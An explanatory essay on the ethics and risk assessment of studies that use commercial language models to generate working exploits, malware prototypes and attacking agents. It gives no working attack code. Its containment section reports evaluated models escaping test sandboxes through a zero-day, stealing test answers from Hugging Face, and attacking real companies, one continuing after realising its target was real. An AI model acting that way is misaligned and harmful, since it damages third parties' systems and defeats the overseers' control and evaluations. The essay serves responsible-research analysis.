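# Dual-use research ethics for studies that generate working offensive code with commercial language models

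## Offensive code, dual use and the choice to publish

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Computer security produces a good deal of it, because defenders need to know how attackers break in, and one way to find out is to write software that does so. Universities and security firms therefore write offensive code, meaning software written to attack a system, as criminal groups do. Since 2023, some of this research has used large language models, AI systems that generate text and code on request. The studies discussed here use commercial language models, which companies sell access to under terms of use, usually through an interface they can monitor. These studies produce working offensive code, meaning code that succeeds against a real system or a realistic copy of one.

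Defenders can learn about an attack before they face it from a study that generates working offensive code, but attackers can also use that code. Researchers must decide whether the code is worth generating, and then how much of it to publish.

### Basic terms

Suppose a company sells an electronic front-door lock that people open with their phones, and a programming mistake in its software lets someone without a key open the door. That mistake is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of security flaws, defines an exploit in its reference page *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* as "software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect". If a researcher writes an exploit to show the company that the door will open, and tries it only on a lock on her own desk, the exploit is a proof of concept. That label depends on her purpose,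 and someone else who gets the file might use the same code to open a stranger's door.

Malware is software that adversaries use to compromise a system, and it does not have to contain an exploit. A fake version of the lock's phone app that copies the owner's codes would be malware even if the lock had no flaw, because the owner would install the app herself.

A patch is a software update in which the company corrects the flaw. Until a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day. Usage varies, however. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, requires the flaw to be previously unknown, while the software company Red Hat requires that no patch exist. The lack of a patch matters more for publication because it determines what defenders can do on the day they read the paper. An n-day is a flaw that the company has already published or fixed but that remains open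 on some systems, in this case the locks whose owners never installed the update.

An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. If told to get into a building, an agent could look for locks, try one, and use the result to choose its next step without a person picking the steps.

The comparison with burglary is imperfect because a burglar's tools take some skill to use and some money to copy. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that once somebody has written a software attack tool, people who do not understand the flaw can use it and copy it for free. In *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2001) argued that the danger from a flaw rises most sharply when a working tool appears, rather than when the flaw is discovered or announced. This was a practitioner's judgement, made without measurements, but it explains why working code gets so much more scrutiny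 than a description of the same flaw.

### Kinds of study

Some studies test whether a model can exploit known flaws (n-days). The researchers set up software that contains one, ask the model to exploit it, and count how often it succeeds. This produces a success rate and perhaps a collection of exploits, each of which works on one flaw and becomes less useful as people patch it. The software used to run the tests may stay useful for longer, since somebody could add new targets to it.

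Researchers build malware prototypes to answer a different question, whether a model can write a hostile program or help run one. The program remains after the study ends. If it doesn't rely on a particular flaw, no single patch will stop it from working. Under CERT/CC's definition, a prototype that has not left the laboratory is not quite malware yet, because no adversary uses it. It becomes malware when someone downloads or steals it, and the researcher may never find out.

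Attacking agents are harder to contain than either. Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an agent that selects and carries out attacks on live or simulated targets. Anyone who obtains such an agent can aim it at a target its makers never considered. Happe, Cito and Wachter, in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), compare building one to teaching students how to break into systems, whereas an ordinary exploit is a tool for a single target. An agent can also become more capable after its makers have finished with it, because users can replace the model inside. The success rate of Cochise, an earlier agent by Happe and Cito, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. If a researcher had judged an agent harmless from its results that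 summer, that judgment might no longer have been safe to rely on by the end of the year.

Developers and some government institutes also test what a model can do before or soon after its release. Happe and colleagues recount that in April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and it limited public access. The public usually sees only a score and a short account of such a test. Others could misuse the model itself, but the developer controls who gets access to it, whereas an academic group with a paid account does not. The risk comes more from running the test than from publishing the results. In two incidents that became public in July 2026, agents under evaluation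 at OpenAI and at Anthropic escaped their test environments and compromised third parties' systems.

These kinds of study overlap, and a paper that presents an agent will often also report its success on known flaws. A study's label matters less to the decision to publish than whether the materials it produces depend on one flaw, one model or neither.

### The layers of a publication

A paper about working offensive code can disclose the code at several levels of detail. Most of the later decisions depend on which level the authors choose.

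| Layer | In the example of the lock | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | A commercial model wrote an exploit that opened the lock in most attempts | Judge how serious the threat is, and know that the attempt can succeed |
| A general description | The type of mistake in the lock, and the broad design of the study | Look for the same mistake elsewhere, or rebuild the work with skill and time |
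| The prompts | The instructions that the researchers gave the model | Repeat the study, for as long as the model answers in the same way |
| The code | The exploit or the agent itself | Run it |

The lower layers in the table become outdated at different rates. Prompts for a commercial model work only while the company allows them to, and the company can monitor for them. Nobody can recall downloaded code, though a patch may make it less effective if it depends on a single flaw. With agents, prompts and code are also harder to separate than they appear in the table, because the prompts are a working part of the tool.

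Happe and Cito recorded what was released with each of the 54 papers they reviewed. The source code was public for 39%. Another 11% held back the full code but printed offensive prompts, so half of the papers included material that readers could use directly. A further 7% cited security reasons for withholding the code or restricting access to it, and 43% did not mention availability. This last group is difficult to interpret, because some researchers may have withheld their code out of caution and others because releasing research code is a nuisance. The audit excluded benchmarks, capability evaluations and programs that only generate exploits, so the percentages describe attacking agents, not the whole field.

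Arguments for publishing code that demonstrates a flaw are older than language models. Schneier held that a company can dismiss a vague report of a flaw as untrue and a detailed report without code as theoretical, and that only demonstration code lets outsiders check whether a patch works. But he also thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute exploits that are easy to use. This distinction worked well enough when most demonstrations needed an expert to operate them. It is hard to apply to an agent, because an agent is designed to do the operating itself.

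### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have argued about publication since at least the late 1980s. In Schneier's telling, people who found a flaw at that time reported it to the software's vendor or to CERT, founded in 1988, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published once a fix was ready. Since nothing became public before the fix, vendors had little reason to hurry. Many flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers instead of fixing the flaws.

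Full disclosure grew out of frustration with this arrangement. Its supporters published the details of flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, to show defenders what they faced and put pressure on vendors. The meaning of the term was never quite settled. According to a 1999 article in the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing research, full disclosure meant spreading information about vulnerabilities and was "not publishing specific vulnerability exploits". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* uses the term more broadly, to mean releasing everything at once, including the proof of concept, typically with no notice to the vendor or less than a day's.

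The best-known criticism of publishing details of software flaws came in 2001 from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. He called the practice "information anarchy" and listed several pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that had appeared after researchers showed how the underlying flaws worked. Schneier granted that attackers read the mailing lists, but replied that they had often known of a flaw for months before the vendor did, and that a return to secrecy would lead vendors to neglect flaws again. Neither man had a count of the attacks that publication had prevented or enabled. They argued from examples and from conflicting predictions of how vendors would behave.

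Coordinated disclosure became the normal compromise. The finder and the vendor agree a timetable, sometimes through a third party, and publish together. CERT/CC notes that they typically leave out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an exploit. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier accepted this compromise but argued that giving vendors a head start works only while they face the threat of full publication. Official advice still reflects some of his impatience. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint publication of American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, tells suppliers to set time frames for fixing and disclosing flaws, and adds that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious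 actors may discover the same flaw on their own.

If an agent built on a language model finds a new flaw, the usual disclosure procedure applies and the researcher tells the vendor. But Happe and Cito found that only one of the 54 papers had identified a new vulnerability, which its authors reported. The others mostly automated attacks that were already known. No vendor can issue a patch for the agent itself, and Happe and colleagues consider the usual procedure practically infeasible for a tool with no particular target. The aim of the procedure still applies, and CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* describes it as helping defenders to act without increasing the attackers' advantage.

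### Dual-use research of concern

Biologists faced a similar problem but had no vendor to turn to. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the modern debate to a 2005 study that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and to later work that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between mammals. The scientists said the knowledge would protect public health, but critics doubted that the benefit justified creating the risk. Restrictions on publishing the H5N1 work lasted only a few months, but a freeze on American federal funding continued until 2017.

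The category of dual-use research of concern came out of this. The usual definition, from a 2004 US National Research Council report known as the Fink Report, covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, the environment or national security. The words "of concern" narrow the category. A kitchen knife also has good and bad uses, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis observe, but nobody regulates research on knives. They suggest demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one criterion for inclusion. They also propose applying the category to research on language models, and they list attacks on computer systems among the harms.

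Happe and colleagues relate the idea more closely to offensive code. For capabilities with very serious consequences, they suggest that a review board should judge how far a tool might spread before its makers publish it, and that research on a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure should stay in isolated environments and out of open publication. They also note that the analogy with biology weakens because a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which keeps most people out, while access to an off-the-shelf model costs very little.

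Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge two failings in the original American guidelines. The guidelines required biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", and few could use that standard to make decisions in the lab. They were also enforced largely through government grants, which the companies that build language models do not depend on. A university group that rents a model may well have public funding, however, so the objection about enforcement has less force for academic studies of offensive code than for the development of the models.

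Offensive code is also hard to classify under some definitions of dual use. *Thorny Roses*, a 2023 study of language technology researchers, reserves the term for the malicious reuse of things that people made without harmful intent, and excludes tasks whose primary uses are harmful. An exploit written for defenders meets the first condition, but whether it is excluded depends on whether its primary use is attack or testing. In the study's survey, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, yet when asked about prevention, they most commonly answered that they took no steps (about 32%). The survey dates from spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and its respondents came almost entirely from Europe and North America.

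### The Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) is an ethical framework for computer security research, and most of the large security conferences now point authors to it in their ethics rules. It is adapted from the Belmont Report of 1979, a founding document of medical research ethics in the United States, and adds a fourth principle to Belmont's three.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, chiefly through informed consent. It also covers people who are affected by the research but are not its subjects. Beneficence is the duty to do no harm, to maximise probable benefits and minimise probable harms, and to assess both systematically. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. Respect for law and public interest, the added principle, requires legal diligence, openness about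 methods and results, and accountability.

For offensive code, the most important change is in scope. Medical ethics boards traditionally ask whether a study has human subjects, and an exploit tested on an isolated machine has none. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues want researchers to ask whether the work could harm humans, directly or indirectly. They therefore include malicious actors, who may use published results, among the people to consider, and they accept that the resulting harm can outweigh the intended benefit. Under the principle of justice, they add that attackers may exploit news of a flaw faster than defenders can repair it, so a disclosure that eventually helps everyone may favour attackers at first.

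The principles can conflict. Openness about methods favours publishing the prompts and code, while beneficence may favour withholding them. *The Menlo Report* offers the standard of a reasonable researcher for such conflicts, not a formula, and anticipates that the community's idea of what is reasonable will change with experience. It also predates commercial language models that can write exploits by a decade. For researchers who use these models, it remains an open question when it is right to produce and document working offensive code, given what defenders would learn and how much publication would add to what attackers can already do.

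## Deciding whether working code is needed and on what terms to make it

A team studying whether a language model can write an exploit can often support the claim it wants to publish without having the model write one. The team should determine whether that is the case before the experiment.

### What working code proves

Suppose the researcher with the electronic lock finds an input that makes its software crash every time. The crash shows that the mistake exists and that an outsider can reach it, which is enough for many manufacturers to start on a patch. But she still doesn't know whether an attacker could open the door, since many crashes never give an attacker control. If the manufacturer dismisses the crash as a nuisance, Schneier's old argument for demonstration code applies, and she may have to build the exploit. If the manufacturer accepts her report, building the exploit would add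 risk and bring little benefit.

When a study measures what a model can do, almost any vulnerable software will serve as the target, because the claim is about the model. Researchers can use an n-day in an old version of the software. The model still produces working code, but that code is useless against patched versions. One weakness is that the training data may have included a published exploit for the same flaw, so a success may reflect memorization more than skill.

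Researchers can also make the result of a successful attack harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, which developers often use to test models. The testers invent a scenario, hide a piece of secret text (the flag) on a machine, and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. The attack has to work from beginning to end, but the flag has no value. Similarly, malware researchers can write a program that leaves a message instead of doing damage.

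| What the authors want to claim | A less dangerous proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This product has a flaw | A crash that others can reproduce | Whether an attacker could gain control |
| This model can exploit flaws | Known flaws in an isolated copy of old software | Whether it could exploit a flaw that nobody has described |
| This agent can complete an attack | A planted secret in a fictional network | Whether it would get past real defences |
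| This malware would be hard to detect | A program that imitates the damage | What traces the real damage would leave |

A team can apply the test by asking whether it could still support each claim in the planned abstract if it had stopped a step earlier. If it could not, it has a reason for working code that it can explain to others. Pressure to make results reproducible is a weaker reason. USENIX now expects authors to share their artifacts when they submit a paper to its security conference, but it accepts an explanation for withholding them, such as wanting to keep an attack out of use until defences are in place. A team therefore does not have to finish an exploit just to have an artifact to submit.

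### Ransomware 3.0

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built a prototype of ransomware, malware that locks, steals or destroys a victim's files and demands money. In *Ransomware 3.0*, they asked whether a language model could run every stage of such an attack without a human operator, how good its decisions would be, and what traces it would leave for defenders to find.

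They tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. For each machine they prepared ten collections of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files planted in each collection. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, made the decisions. On average the smaller model picked out 63% of the planted files and the larger one 69%, and the attack then succeeded on 90% and 96% of the files they had picked. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* gives a single range of 63 to 96% for sensitive files correctly flagged, which appears to combine these two measures. On the controller, both models found fewer than half of the planted files. Both models refused some requests, the larger one more often, but the refusals did not stop the attack.

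The prototype started on a machine that was already infected. It had no means of spreading to other machines or evading security software, and it did not negotiate a ransom. Raz and colleagues therefore showed that a model can run the middle part of a ransomware attack on its own.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The team ran the open-weight models on its own hardware, so it estimated the cost from the prices for GPT-5, a commercial model, and got roughly $0.70. The estimate leaves out the hardware, the development work and whatever an attacker would spend on getting into the machine first.

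Raz and colleagues gave two reasons for avoiding commercial models. Providers block requests about ransomware and may suspend the account, and any attacker with ordinary hardware can download and use an open-weight model without a provider. The second reason is scientifically stronger because it matches the threat they wanted to study. But their results do not show how well the attack would have worked on a commercial model whose provider was monitoring requests.

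Whether the team needed working ransomware depends on the research question. To study the traces the prototype left, they recorded processor, disk and network activity while it encrypted files on the server. They saw few of the bursts of activity that usually reveal ransomware. A harmless imitation could not have produced that measurement, although it comes from only one monitored run. No such measurement depended on the functions that stole and destroyed files. Those functions supported only the claim that the attack was feasible, and a program that listed the files it would have deleted might have supported that claim nearly as well.

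The team kept its experiments in an isolated environment and wrote that it had released no usable samples. During testing, however, it had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. According to iTnews, it had not clearly marked the file as academic work. On 26 August the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researcher Anton Cherepanov explained in an interview with ESET that he reviews new VirusTotal uploads daily and had found the file there. Two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the company learned where the file had come from. It updated its announcement on 3 September.

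ESET was more careful than some of the coverage. It had seen no attacks with PromptLock and thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* also says that the program does not work outside the laboratory. This makes the upload less dangerous but does not remove the danger, because a file that does not run can still show how it was built. ESET, for example, described the design publicly before the program's makers came forward.

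The team could have avoided most of this with little effort. It could have scanned the prototype with antivirus software on its own isolated machines. If it needed VirusTotal, it could have included a line of text in the file with the university's name and a contact address, so that Cherepanov would know whom to ask. A criminal could copy such a line into real malware, so people need a way to verify it, such as a page on the university's website listing the files' fingerprints (short codes calculated from their contents). The team could also have warned the larger antivirus companies before the upload.

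Raz drew another lesson, telling iTnews that the episode showed such systems were sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. The episode is weak evidence for that, because ESET had suspected a proof of concept and mainly did not know who had written it, which is hard to tell from code of any quality.

### Keeping the experiment contained

The upload was a storage failure. Storage is easy to neglect because it comes after the interesting part of the work. Containment begins with the targets, which should be copies of software on machines that the team controls and can reset after every run, as the New York group's were.

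Cutting off the internet is harder because an agent built on a commercial model has to send its requests to the provider's servers. A team can block every other connection, but in 2026 three large developers found that similar arrangements can fail.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under test had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and had taken the test answers from its database. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had limited their network access to an internal service for installing software, but the models got out through a zero-day in that service. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and had begun to contain it before OpenAI contacted them.

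The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had not broken out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests, had left the internet connection open, although the models' instructions said there was none. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a harmful software package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

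Google confirmed a similar case in September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies in May, again during tests run by Irregular, which had mistakenly given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain. Google said it had made sure the companies knew and that they had suffered no damage. Before this disclosure, Google had been one of the few AI developers not to have disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

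The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, describes Anthropic's particular mix of tests and may not apply to a university group that plans a few hundred runs. If the group has one test environment and its connection is open by mistake, every run is exposed.

Anthropic listed several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Staff could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped too. A small team can take all of these precautions, but instructions can't force a model to stay in scope. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, and another reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation.

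Human approval of risky steps is a further but limited check. Happe and colleagues regard it as a way for well-meaning operators to prevent accidents. A malicious operator will approve the attack. They also point out that people lose oversight when an agent carries out many hidden steps after a single request. Approval is therefore likely to work better at a fixed point, such as the first contact with any address not on an agreed list, than as a general permission at the start.

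Researchers must also secure their results after the runs end. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face incident and restricted its researchers' access to it. A research group can treat a finished exploit in much the same way, by keeping it encrypted on a machine without outside connections, naming the people who may open it, and setting a date for its deletion. All these precautions protect outsiders from the experiment, but they do not protect anyone from what readers do with the published results, a risk that papers often leave out.

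### What the providers allow

Anyone who uses a commercial model for this work also needs its provider's permission, and the rules change quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted the requests it blocked into two groups. It treated ransomware development as almost always malicious, and researchers could not get that block lifted through an ordinary application. It put exploits and offensive tools in the other group because they have legitimate defensive uses. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access for its newer models.

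| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

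At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, among other things. It also keeps most participants' data so that it can look for misuse. If a researcher is working with an unpatched flaw, the provider may then hold a record of it.

An academic study that generates exploits would normally need Red Team Access, which a researcher cannot apply for alone. A university can apply as an organisation, but the evidence Anthropic requests at this level suits companies' own security teams, testing firms and government teams. It includes professional certificates, reports for clients and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test. None of the listed categories describes a research group that wants to measure what a model can do. A prototype like Ransomware 3.0 would probably be excluded anyway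 because it writes ransom demands.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Security researchers and teams can express interest in more capable or permissive models, which OpenAI offers by invitation and which are still subject to its usage policies. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI began offering vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers a model with fewer obstacles to legitimate work in April 2026. Some partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused to answer dual-use questions.

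Both companies acknowledge that their safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* attributes this problem to rules based on a request's topic or the user's stated purpose. It reports that three leading models gave different answers to two technically identical requests because the stated purposes differed. Irregular, which ran the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models reached real systems, proposes rating the content of a request instead. Experts would judge how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for something similar. For now, experts have to rate each request by hand and in isolation, but a research team could ask the same questions about its own plan before applying for access.

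Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw verified access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre called on AI companies to offer a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts when they test models under agreed rules. The proposal was meant for people who look for faults in the models. It suits a study of a model's safeguards better than one that uses the model to write an exploit for another company's software, because the provider cannot waive that company's legal rights.

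Some researchers may still conclude that they have to break the terms of use. Their case is strongest if they want to learn whether a provider's safeguards work, since a provider that approves every study in advance can choose who tests it. Their case is much weaker if they only need a capable model to write code, because using an open-weight model or applying for verified access may be enough. Either way, they should be able to show that they asked for permission, or explain why asking would have spoiled the result, and they should have put no third party at risk. *The Menlo Report* asks for openness about methods and for accountability, so researchers who break the terms and don't disclose it in the paper have no good defence, whatever they found.

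### The provider's two roles

A study that gets a commercial model to write offensive code may embarrass the model's provider, and the researchers may have broken the provider's terms. The provider is also one of the few parties that can act on the finding, because it can adjust its safeguards, look for similar requests from other customers and suspend accounts. Software vendors have long been in a similar position, but they usually cannot stop a determined researcher from examining a product he has bought, whereas a model provider can close his account.

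After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held even more roles at once. Its models had caused the harm, it was investigating its own conduct, and it was helping the victim, which it let into its trusted-access programme. It arranged for two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic opened talks with METR about a review of Anthropic's own incidents. Outside review is a reasonable way to address this conflict of interest, provided the reviewers can see the records and publish their findings.

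Academic researchers can use coordinated disclosure with a model provider much as they would with a software vendor, without giving the provider a veto over publication. If the study also finds a flaw in someone else's software, they should tell that vendor first, because changing the model's safeguards does not fix the flaw. The maker of an open-weight model can do less, because it cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

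### The law in brief

A provider's permission to use its model does not include permission to attack anyone's computer. Most countries make it a crime to enter a system without authorisation, which is another reason to stay on machines that the team controls. Some laws also cover the tools. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit an offence by making a tool that they intend someone to use in such a crime, or by supplying one that they believe is likely to be used that way. Researchers who write an exploit for defenders lack that intention, but publishing it also raises the question of what they believed readers would do with it. In the United States, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. The department could withdraw that policy, and the policy does not prevent private lawsuits.

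Export controls may apply to researchers who send code to colleagues abroad. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list, and the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also covers it. Happe and colleagues recount that critics objected that the controls would hinder routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. After protests from researchers and large vendors between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to apply the Wassenaar text as first written, and the members narrowed it to allow benign security work. A team with partners in several countries still has reason to consult its university's export office before sharing a working tool.

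The European Union's AI Act exempts research activities, and the incidents of 2026 have started a dispute over how far the exemption goes. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies.

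The Commission considers that the duties of companies providing advanced models apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts who were less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. A model still in testing has not reached that moment, even if it has already broken into a real system. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin wants regulators to clarify which precautions they can demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

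These duties fall on the companies that provide the models. They would not normally apply to a university group that pays to use one, though the group could still be affected if providers respond by restricting what outsiders may test.

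## Estimating marginal risk

A team deciding whether to publish needs to estimate how much harm its own paper would add. This marginal risk is the difference between the risk if the team publishes and the risk in a stated baseline, the situation it uses for comparison. Total risk covers all the harm from such attacks, whatever contributed to it. Some of that harm would occur without the paper, because criminals were breaking into computers long before language models could help them and would continue even if every researcher stopped publishing.

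The marginal risk is R₁ − R₀, where R₀ is the yearly harm the team expects under the baseline and R₁ is the yearly harm it expects after publication. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that this difference is generally easier to measure than the total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to estimate their probability with much confidence, but a comparison can be useful even when both estimates are rough.

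The team should state the difference as an amount, not as a percentage. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, which are so rare that the rise might not mean one extra death in a year. Likewise, a tool that doubles attacks on an obscure electronic lock may do less harm than one that increases attacks on a popular email server by 1%. Koessler and colleagues call this stating the increase in absolute terms, which can confuse readers because Williams and colleagues use "absolute risk" for the total risk.

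### Six steps, applied to a paper on patched flaws

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adapts the way security engineers analyse threats into a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. Like a downloaded model, a published paper can't be taken back, but it usually gives people less. A paper or prompt mostly teaches them how to use a capability that another company supplies, while a downloaded model gives them the capability itself. How much published code gives them varies, since an exploit runs by itself but an agent needs a model to work.

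A hypothetical team sets up old versions of thirty programs, each with a flaw that the maker has since patched, and finds that a commercial model can exploit twenty of them. The team wants to publish the success rate but hasn't decided whether to release the prompts and exploits.

Estimating marginal risk starts with identifying who might misuse the publication, with what resources, and how. An open-weight model can be misused in many ways, and Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for often lumping different cyber threats together, although finding flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. A team publishing a single study can be more specific. Its most plausible attacker has little skill and a paid account with a model provider, and wants to get into machines whose owners never installed the patches. An intelligence agency with its own exploit writers would gain very little.

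Next, the team describes the existing risk, which is what this attacker could do if the paper did not exist. People attacked patched flaws before language models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues mention Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testing, as one of the older tools. The team can check whether each of its twenty flaws already has a public exploit. If sixteen do, publishing another exploit for each of those mostly duplicates an existing risk. The team needs to estimate the risk from the other four separately, because an average over all twenty would hide it.

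The third thing to assess is existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues list layered security, which keeps one flaw from exposing a whole network, and rewards for people who report flaws. Rewards hardly matter once a patch exists. The main defence is then installing it, so the team needs at least a rough idea of how many exposed machines still lack it. The provider's monitoring is also a defence, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that it makes a model safe. Looking for flaws is often legitimate work, and a provider may not be able to tell which customers mean harm.

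For the fourth step, evidence of added risk, the team has to compare two attackers who have the same model and the same public descriptions of the flaws, only one of whom has the paper. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with open-weight models, and they judged the marginal risk of those models to be low. The paper's marginal risk depends on what the team releases. The success rate might persuade someone to try generating exploits. The prompts would reduce the experimenting an attacker has to do, and the four new exploits would eliminate it.

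The team then asks how easily people could defend against the added risk. Owners might install patches faster after reading the paper, and the provider could block the prompts. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to use language models as well, for instance to widen the coverage of automated software tests. These responses take time, and some machines are hard to patch. An old industrial controller may remain vulnerable for years, so four exploits for controllers would worry the team more than four for web browsers that update automatically overnight.

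Finally, the team should write down its uncertainties and assumptions, such as the share of machines without the patch, and say which assumptions would change its decision if wrong. The 2024 judgement of low risk, for example, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Anyone who cites that judgement today should check whether those assumptions still hold.

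On these assumptions, the success rate adds little risk, the prompts add somewhat more while the provider lets them work, and the four exploits account for most of the risk. A single estimate for the whole paper would have hidden these differences. The method does not settle whether to publish because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot weigh benefits against risks and does not account for dangers nobody has thought of.

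They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but that it cannot by itself establish an increase in risk. Authors who want to publish also cannot use an incomplete analysis to show that risk did not increase.

### Choosing a baseline

The team chose to give both attackers in its comparison a current model. A different baseline could make the same paper look much more dangerous. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems (for example, by allowing only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the developers were inconsistent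 about which baseline they meant.

| Baseline | Comparison for the paper on patched flaws | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | An attacker with the model and the paper, against one with neither | Attributes to the paper what the model already made possible |
| Post-AI | Two attackers with today's models, one of whom has the paper | Changes with every new model and can hide a rising total |
| Human performance | The model against people of a stated skill | Depends heavily on who those people are and how long they get |
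| A competitor's product | The team's tool against another that attackers can already get | Requires reliable knowledge of the other tool |

The post-AI baseline is the most relevant to the decision to publish, because the models would still be available if the paper were withheld. The pre-AI baseline shows how much more attackers can do now than before they had AI help, which matters more to a government or to the company that built the model.

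A human baseline can help readers interpret a success rate. Twenty exploits out of thirty is less impressive if a competent student could write twenty-five in an afternoon, but alarming if professionals would need a month. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that comparisons with human performance need more rigour and fuller reporting of methods. Testing three colleagues gives a weak baseline for human performance.

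Developers also compare a model with its predecessor. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares the model's scores on forty public hacking challenges with those of the earlier Nova Pro. A research group could similarly compare its new work with its previous paper. This is convenient, but it doesn't measure what attackers can get elsewhere.

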